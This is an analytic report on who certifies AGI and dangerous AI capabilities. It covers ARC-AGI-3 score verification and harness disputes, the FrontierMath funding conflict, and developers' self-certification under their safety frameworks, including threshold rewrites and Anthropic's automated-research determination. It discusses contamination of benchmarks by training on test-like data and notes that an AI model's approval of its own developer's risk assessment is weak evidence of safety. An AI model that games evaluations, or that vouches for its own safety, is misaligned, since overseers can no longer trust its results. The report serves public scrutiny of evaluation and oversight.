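The Information reported that Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after 2036, while Kalshi's price implied a 73 percent chance that a company would announce it before 2031. The two prices come from different dates and different groups of traders, and Manifold's traders use play money. Still, the gap is what one would expect if many people think a company will announce AGI well before they would agree that it exists. Manifold's traders considered Google DeepMind the most likely to develop AGI first, ahead of OpenAI.

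Sometimes the chance of an announcement is the right thing to measure. Before October 2025, Microsoft had good reason to care how likely OpenAI's board was to declare AGI, even if the declaration was mistaken. Microsoft could have used a market price as a warning, but it could not have insured itself against losing billions in a market with about $9,000 of liquidity.

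## How the ARC Prize Foundation verifies claimed scores

The ARC Prize Foundation tests how well AI models solve puzzles their developers aren't supposed to have seen, whereas settling a market on an announcement means checking what a company said. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed the first of these puzzle tests in 2019, founded the nonprofit in 2024 with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. The foundation runs companies' models on its own tasks and publishes the scores under unusually detailed public rules.

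In September 2026, people cited the ARC Prize Foundation's results for GPT-6 Astra to argue that AGI had arrived. The foundation had correctly verified two different scores for that model on the same test, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a system

The test consists of 135 short video games. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells each turn and chooses one of at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns. The player gets no instructions and must work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. An easy first level lets the player discover the basic rules, and later levels combine them.

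The score depends on whether the model finishes and how many actions it takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, it earns (h/a)² for that level, capped slightly above the human standard. A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 earns 25 percent, and one that takes 100 earns 1 percent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that completes only the first four can earn at most 10/15 of the credit, or 67 percent.

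ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that "Humans score 100%", which means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. Most individuals do much worse. Players completed the whole game in 145 of the 342 attempts at the 25 public games (42 percent), according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI later estimated from the same logs that the average tester would score 48 percent. A model that scores close to 100 percent is therefore far better at these games than the average person who tried them.

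Within weeks of the launch, the foundation also changed the baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player among those who finished it, because a single lucky run could set the old baseline. It raised the ceiling for each level at the same time. ARC Prize put the combined effect at half a percentage point, which is too small to matter here, but the changes show that the foundation can revise the scale after publishing it.

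### How a score becomes verified

The foundation divides the games into three sets: 25 public games that anyone can play, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 reserved for its prize competition. Scores on the public games are weak evidence of a model's ability. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that gets 100 percent on all of them by replaying human players' moves.

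Under its testing policy, the ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models itself, using code that anyone can inspect. It has to send the semi-private games to the developer's servers, because the model runs there. Developers must agree not to keep a copy of the data. The foundation acknowledges that some tasks may leak anyway, which is why it calls the set semi-private.

As one safeguard, the foundation compares a model's scores on the public and semi-private games. For outside submissions on ARC-AGI-3, the two scores must be within 15 percentage points. The foundation's policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, but its technical paper describes them as easier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description. Someone relying on the policy could mistake an ordinary gap for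 an odd one or miss a suspicious one.

Secret tasks can also resemble tasks that a developer has trained on. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, the foundation noticed that the model used the right color for each number code, although the prompt didn't explain the codes or name the test. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model had learned from ARC data. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, and the model can then do well on a hidden set it has never seen. The foundation made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones to prevent this, but it can't rule out such training because it doesn't inspect training data.

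The ARC Prize Foundation chooses which models to test, mainly from companies whose commercial services earn more than $10 million a month. It publishes the score from a single run, not an average, within 30 days of a model's release. Three academics review the methods but not each result. Developers may display a badge next to a verified score. Everyone else can post results on a separate community leaderboard, which the foundation reviews lightly and doesn't normally verify.

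Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reported that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, using Strands Agents' own software around the model. The foundation's verified score for Opus 5 is 30.16 percent. Strands Agents could well be telling the truth, but it doesn't have access to the semi-private games, so its score measures something different from the foundation's.

The policy also caps the cost of any semi-private run at $10,000, and the foundation has had trouble with this limit since OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. That model scored 75.7 percent on the first ARC test within the limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing, as Chollet wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2024). Chollet disclosed the extra computing and that OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimated that the larger run cost $20,000 per task. The foundation's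 verified score was accurate, but customers couldn't buy the version it tested, and *ARC-AGI-2* reported that a version OpenAI later released to the public scored 53 percent at its medium setting.

All of GPT-6 Astra's published runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost more than $17,000, and one cost almost $50,000. Yet the foundation's policy still limits each run to $10,000, and the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* say it shows only systems that cost less than that. In June, after Claude Opus 4.8 had also exceeded the limit, the foundation promised a hard maximum per game, according to a copy of its posts in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Testing Astra anyway was probably the right decision, since the result was of wide interest and the foundation published the costs. But a smaller developer would have good reason to complain if the foundation refused to test its model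 because it was too expensive.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

As of March, the foundation planned to run its official leaderboard without harnesses, the software built around a model. It had tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that Duke University researchers had developed using three of the public games. On a variant of one other game, the harness raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. On another, the model scored 0 with and without it. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with a harness mostly reflect the ingenuity of the people who wrote it.

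Even the simplest test needs software that controls what the model remembers from one move to the next. Models like Astra reason privately before each move. The foundation's software discarded that reasoning after every action, and it also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to this loss of information. For example, if the model works out on its fortieth move that pushing a blue block twice opens a gate, it has to work this out again on the forty-first unless it wrote it down in its visible reply.

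OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a conversation when it gets too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text. The result also cast doubt on some of the foundation's earlier conclusions. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models to find the failures of understanding behind their very low scores. OpenAI saw similar confusion in Sol and traced much of it to the test software.

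Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if developers use different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as the foundation reports the settings and costs clearly.

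By the time OpenAI released Astra, the foundation had two official harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's system to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and compact long conversations. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports Astra's score and cost at each reasoning setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
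|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores come from different rows. The harness adds 45 points at the "high" setting and 36 at "max". The 99.9 percent score is the best of six single runs, but the others are so close that luck can't explain much of the result. Scores are more erratic with the Standard harness, where Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. One run per setting isn't enough to tell whether that was chance.

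The same gap appeared with the next model. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes the foundation's Standard score for GPT-6.2 Astra as 70.3 percent. The choice of harness can also change which company is ahead. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the Standard harness, well above OpenAI's model. The foundation lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent, presumably with the adapter, which is slightly below OpenAI's score.

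The foundation defends the Standard score as a comparison of models under the same minimal conditions, and it thinks a future AGI ought to be able to solve the games under those conditions. Outsiders can also read the notes the model relies on. With the adapter, nobody outside the developer can read the reasoning that the model carries from move to move, so the foundation can count the moves but can't see all the reasoning behind them. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* accepts that the gains are real but warns that customers who depend on hidden reasoning stored by one company will find it hard to leave.

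The best argument for the adapter score is that the foundation's human testers remembered their reasoning throughout a game, so a model that has to start again each turn is at a disadvantage they didn't have. Customers also use the model with its memory switched on. The adapter score is therefore better for comparing Astra, as people use it, with a human player. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, though it favors models that happen to take good notes.

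The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for declaring an AGI era based on the 99.9 percent score. The headline is too harsh, since a harness that only preserves a model's own reasoning can't add reasoning the model never did. Comparing scores across harnesses is more misleading. The foundation's results list puts GPT-5.6's 7.78 percent in July and GPT-6's 99.95 percent in September in the same column, which looks like a gain of 92 points in eight weeks. Comparing Sol's score with Astra's Standard score gives a gain of 55 points, which is still extraordinary.

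Suppose a company had signed a contract in March to pay an AI developer when the developer's model scored 85 percent on the "official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard". In September, the developer would have cited the model's score of 99.9 percent, and the company would have cited its score of 62.7 percent. The developer could argue that the foundation now recognizes both harnesses, and the company could argue that the official leaderboard had no harness when they signed. Verification would have confirmed both scores, but they would still have needed a judge to decide which one the contract meant.

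### What a full score would prove

Before Astra, the foundation sometimes wrote as though its test could show when AGI had arrived. Its early page *ARC-AGI-3* stated that people could declare AGI once they had built a system that learned as efficiently as humans. In April 2026 the foundation wrote "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt" when it introduced its data on human players.

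Five months later Astra, with the adapter, needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize wrote that Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity" by this measure, but it also wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It noted that it had warned at the launch that mastering ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI.

The foundation had stated the warning before anyone could pass, though it may look like moving the goalposts. Lukas Donkers, one of the game designers, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a solved benchmark wouldn't mean AGI, but an unsolved one would mean people could be "very confident" that AGI hadn't arrived. The foundation also defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is much more than the games can show. The games have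 fixed rules and definite endings, unlike learning to run a school or comfort a patient.

Donkers's second claim is more doubtful. If a flaw in the harness can hold a capable model's score down, a low score isn't strong evidence that AGI is absent. The software partly caused Sol's low score, and nobody outside the foundation's discussions with OpenAI seems to have had much reason to discount that score before July. The same problem affects the foundation's belief that an AGI should master the games with the Standard harness. On that view, the scores of 62.7 and 70.3 percent still count against OpenAI's models, but a person who forgot their unwritten thoughts between moves might not do well either. The foundation could test this by interrupting human players and making them rely on their notes to continue.

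### Money, founders and the next test

The foundation started as a small, self-funded project and has since taken money from the companies it tests. ARC Prize announced five AI labs as sponsors in November 2025. In early 2026, its *Contribute to Open AI Progress* listed donations of $100,000 from Google and an undisclosed amount from the investment firm a16z. AI Engineer's *ARC Prize Foundation* reported contributions of $2 million from Ndea and $1 million from Elon Musk's xAI as of August 2026.

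There is no sign that donors get better scores. The foundation promises that sponsors get no early access to tasks and no control over what it tests or publishes. It lists a September score of 10.05 percent for Grok 4.7, made by its sponsor xAI, while Astra scored almost 100 percent that month. Publishing a sponsor's poor score is good evidence that the foundation means to keep its promise.

Influence over the tests is harder to exclude. Under the policy, sponsors have no "special influence" over benchmark development. Yet ARC Prize's donation page offers selected donors a place in advisory groups "contributing to next-gen benchmark criteria", and large donors a possible seat on the board. The foundation could keep both promises, for example by asking donors for ideas and using few of them. But an AI company that helps choose what the next test measures could steer it toward its own strengths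 without seeing a task.

A less obvious conflict involves Ndea, an AI lab started by the foundation's founders, Chollet and Knoop. Both sit on the foundation's board, whose only other listed member is its president, Greg Kamradt. Board members must disclose an interest in any lab whose models the foundation tests and stay out of decisions about that lab. No Ndea model appears among the foundation's results from June to November 2026, so the rule, read literally, may not apply to Ndea. It also doesn't keep people with a stake in Ndea out of decisions about its competitors, such as how to test OpenAI's models or when to replace a benchmark those models have beaten. A neutral board majority would be a simple remedy.

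The foundation also works closely with the developers it judges. Kamradt joined OpenAI's livestream for o3 in 2024, and Sam Altman spoke with Chollet at the launch of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Kamradt calling Astra "the best model we've ever tested". The statement was probably true, and a verifier has to talk to developers to test unreleased models properly. Still, a verifier that appears in a company's advertising will find it more awkward to withdraw a score later.

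Prize money creates a weaker incentive than one might expect, because the foundation offers its $2 million in 2026 only to entrants who publish their solutions. OpenAI therefore gets nothing for Astra's score. In earlier years the grand prize depended on an entry reaching 85 percent, which gave the foundation a financial reason to keep the test hard. Nobody reached 85 percent in 2024 or 2025, and for 2026 the foundation has guaranteed the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize to the best team.

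The foundation's greatest power is writing the next test. It introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, after o3 had done well on the first version, and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. Frontier models scored below 1 percent on the third version at its launch and almost 100 percent within six months. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. It describes its goal as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and people, so every new version starts from something AI does badly. Because the foundation attracts donations by measuring this gap, it also has an interest in the gap persisting.

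It still makes sense for researchers to replace beaten tests, because a benchmark can't distinguish between leading models that all score 98 percent. Old results remain available and unchanged when a new version comes out. Replacement is a problem only if someone uses the series as a criterion for AGI. Anyone who does should name the version, the harness and the pass mark, because a system that meets a criterion tied to "the current ARC-AGI test" might no longer meet it once a new version is released.

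### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A similar conflict over a mathematics benchmark turned out worse. In November 2024, Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems, many of them hard enough to take a specialist hours or days. On December 20, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 percent, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement, in a revised version of its paper, that OpenAI had supported the work.

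OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of them, along with their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch, and he thought Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

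There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the promise. But the company had paid for the test, could read the answers, and announced its own score, so outsiders largely had to trust the result. ARC Prize also takes money from developers, but it discloses its donors, and no developer is supposed to see the hidden games before testing.

Epoch then disclosed what OpenAI owned and could see, and began withholding the solutions to about 50 problems. It also ran its own tests, and measured a score of about 10 percent for o3 when OpenAI released the model in April 2025. The earlier figure could still have been correct, because Epoch tested a different version of the model on a somewhat different set of problems, probably with less computing power. For Tier 4, a later and harder set that OpenAI also funded, Epoch disclosed the funding from the start and withheld the solutions to 20 problems.

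Withheld solutions help outsiders judge whether a model was trained on the answers. If a model solved 95 percent of the problems whose answers OpenAI had, but 60 percent of similarly difficult problems whose answers were withheld, people would suspect that it had been. In September 2026 the AGI Society listed a score of 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4, as reported by OpenAI. That score would be more convincing with a separate figure for the 20 withheld problems.

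## Developers whose boards and officers certify their own systems

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each promised to add safeguards when their models reach certain levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help a beginner make a biological weapon, whereas a score published by the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't require a developer to do anything. The levels are in regular use, and each company defines its own, tests its own models, and decides when one has reached a level. None of the companies has a level named AGI, but all three have one for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. OpenAI's board could also decide whether the company had reached AGI under the Microsoft contract, though it never publicly did so.

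### From test results to a decision

Anthropic describes its process in the most detail. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, specialists at the company write a Risk Report every three to six months on the models it has released and some it uses only internally. Colleagues criticize the draft, and trusted outsiders usually do too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead.

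The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, normally receive the report after that decision. They have to approve it only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the policy, decides how to interpret it, and receives complaints that the company has broken it. One person therefore helps write, interpret and apply the criterion. The best internal check is probably that at least 200 employees see the unredacted report, since any of them could object if the public version is misleading. A third party also reviews compliance about once a year, but only checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were correct.

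Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of one of the report's risk assessments. Claude's criticism could be useful, but its approval is weak evidence that Claude is safe.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, defines two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Staff report test results to a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees, which advises whether to treat a model as having reached a level and whether its safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

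Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets an alert threshold below each "critical capability level" so that testers get a warning before a model reaches that level. Google can release a model that has reached a level only after one of its governance bodies accepts a safety case, which is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

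| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Four thresholds: two for weapons, one for misaligned AI, one for automated research | High and Critical in three areas | Critical capability levels, with earlier alert thresholds |
| Who writes the assessment | Internal specialists | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Staff who test the model and its safeguards |
| Who recommends | No separate body, though colleagues comment | Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety experts |
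| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An internal governance body |
| Who can overrule | The board, through its general authority over officers | The board and its safety committee | Nobody outside Google |
| What outsiders see | Redacted Risk Reports, system cards (reports on new models), some outside reviews | System cards | Model cards and, for some models, a longer safety report |

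### Safeguards before proof

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it intended for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 describes one trial in which small groups had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would not. The measured ratio was below 2.8, but each average had a margin of plus or minus 13 points, so the true ratio could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. Anthropic had ruled out the dangerous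 level for every earlier model, but it concluded that it could not clearly do so for Opus 4 and turned on the protections, which included filters that block dangerous questions and answers and tighter security against theft of the model.

OpenAI did much the same on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. A model is High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High anyway and added automated monitoring of conversations about biology. It could act quickly because it had already started preparing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had announced stronger safeguards in June as its models approached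 the High level.

Both companies followed a precautionary rule, under which someone who wants to release a model without safeguards has to show that it isn't dangerous. If the tests are inconclusive, the company applies the safeguards. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which falls on whoever wants the safeguards.

The arithmetic is the same as for a company deciding whether to declare AGI. If omitting needed safeguards would do 50 times as much harm as adding unneeded ones (an invented ratio), the company should add safeguards whenever it sees more than about a 2 percent chance that the model has reached the level that requires them. A company can therefore treat a model as High while believing that it probably isn't. A court or panel would later learn little about what ChatGPT agent could do from its High designation.

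Safeguards can also have gaps even when they are turned on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had not noticed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary on the report.

Narrow safeguards disrupt little, since most customers never ask how to make a pathogen, but a precaution that requires a developer to stop work disrupts a great deal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. A Critical model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't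 yet meet stricter security requirements, and monitored the rest. This may well have been a proportionate response to a possibility, but it was less cautious than OpenAI's approach in biology, where the company had treated an unproven level as though a model had reached it.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

In a November 10, 2026 filing for its stock offering, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", referring to the threshold for automated AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models.

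Under the policy, Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other, which it relied on in November, is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal pace, and automation of research must plausibly account for much of the doubling. The normal pace is both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. If AI would normally make a ninefold gain in a year (in Anthropic's example, by tripling both computing power and efficiency), twice the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year.

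Anthropic had found it harder and harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2025) determined that Claude Opus 4 did not cross an earlier version of it. When it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February Risk Report's section on AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey on how people used the models was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the risk.

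The public version of Anthropic's August report acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. With the ninefold baseline, that is a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own range for the speedup was roughly 1.3 to 3, which is equivalent to a gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold.

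Experts who looked at this evidence disagreed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they hadn't. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded on November 6 that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. She works at METR but had read only the public version of its findings.

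Other readers cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This concern is fair, because publishing how to accelerate AI research could increase the risk that the threshold is about. But the removal leaves the public with Anthropic's conclusion but not most of the reasons for it.

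Anthropic's use of forecasts makes the determination even harder to check, because it didn't say which future models it had in mind or how fast it expected them to make progress. Allowing forecasts makes sense, because a company that waits for a benchmark to show faster progress will act late, months after the research behind that progress. But an outsider who disputes a measurement can ask to see the data, while a forecast also depends on plans that only the company knows.

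The determination is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's duty to get an outside review. Anthropic must commission one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. The day before the filing, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Read literally, the policy therefore lets Anthropic meet the threshold as a company without having a model that triggers the review. Anthropic will probably commission one anyway, because outside review is among the steps it plans to take at this threshold, along with logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats.

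### OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has stronger formal powers than any comparable body at Anthropic. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can require safeguards and halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI but only observes meetings of the for-profit company's board. On safety and security, the for-profit's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

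How well this works depends on what the committee learns and when. Two of OpenAI's directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. The committee is also only partly independent, since its other members also sat on the company's board when the agreement took effect. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has found nothing wrong or rarely objects.

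Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts mainly by appointing directors. It elects and can remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Since April 2026, it has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. It had not demanded a review when The Next Web covered the August report in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

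The stock listing in November gave Anthropic's founders more lasting control. Just before it, Anthropic was to issue a special share to a company owned by its seven founders. The share would carry 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Other shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders to elect a board that would loosen the safety levels to raise profits, though they can sell their shares.

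Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. The founders include Dario Amodei, who makes the determinations as chief executive, so if Mowshowitz is right, Amodei shares the power to overrule the body that is supposed to check him. The employees might refuse to join in, but those who own stock have a financial reason to want fewer delays.

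The listing also made Anthropic disclose more. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph in its filings. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company selling shares can be liable for leaving out a material risk, so investors may have learned of the determination sooner than they would have under Anthropic's safety policy alone.

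### What the law makes developers disclose

California and the European Union have made parts of self-certification compulsory. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, describes company frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for both sets of rules. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how it complies with the rules, but kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for its decisions.

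Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and send the state summaries of how they assessed the risks of models used internally. Developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which was about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue in late 2026. California can therefore punish a company for lying about its tests or ignoring its own framework, but not for setting its thresholds too high.

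The European Union's code of practice offers developers a way to comply with the AI Act. Before releasing a model, developers that sign the safety chapter, as all three companies have, must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and their reasons for considering those risks acceptable. They must also involve independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The regulator therefore sees more than the public does and has a chance to disagree. But the developer still makes the first determination, and the regulator, which has far fewer specialists, would have to find any mistakes.

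### Expert judges who can rewrite the test

Developers have advantages as judges of their own systems. They can test a model months before outsiders can use it, and they see its training data, its failures and how their own staff use it. They employ many of the people who know how to measure dangerous capabilities. They can also act faster than a court could. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra after a few days of tests, tightened security and told the public the next day.

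These are good reasons for developers to run the tests, but not for them to have the final word. METR read Anthropic's private report and found weaknesses in the public one, so outsiders with enough access can assess the same evidence. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for the industry if third parties decided whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws requiring testing and auditing.

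The main argument against self-certification is that a company can change a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic did this on May 26, 2026, when it changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported in August that its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, they might well have met it.

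Anthropic plausibly explained that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". If a well-funded team can't design a new pathogen because it lacks a world-class specialist, the threshold should depend on whether AI can replace that specialist, and "significantly help" is vague enough to cover a good search engine. But Anthropic chose wording that benefited it when its models were already close to the old threshold. In its favor, it published both the change and the finding about uplift, so readers can apply the old threshold themselves. Keeping the old threshold in force alongside the new one for another six months would have been more convincing.

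Companies can also change the safeguards that a level requires. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. The company called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it announced that it had put ASL-3 security in place for Opus 4.

OpenAI made larger changes in April 2025. It stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), and replaced its category for models that act autonomously with one for AI self-improvement. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the changes, approved of the stronger biology thresholds but regretted the loss of the lower risk levels, which had helped show how close a model was to the dangerous levels.

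Anthropic's biggest policy rewrite, in February 2026, changed what happens when a model reaches a capability level. The first version of the policy required Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The rewrite replaced this commitment with Anthropic's own plans and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if others don't. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Under the current policy, it must delay a model that crosses the research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, though it could rarely be sure of that.

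Less than nine months after dropping the commitment to pause, Anthropic determined that it had met the research threshold. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He described the company's steps as voluntary, so Anthropic can also decide for itself when to end the pause.

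## Proposals for independent and public certifiers

Several outside bodies could take some of these decisions away from developers, but most can only report what they find. The European Commission has the strongest powers, because it can put a model in a legal category that brings new duties. None of the bodies in the table is responsible for declaring AGI.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may inspect | What it can declare | What follows |
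|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | EU governments and Parliament | EU budget | Documents, the model and, if needed, its source code | That a model has "systemic risk" | Extra duties, with fines for breaking them |
| EU scientific panel | The Commission | EU budget | Research, and information the Commission requests for it | A "qualified alert" | The Commission may act |
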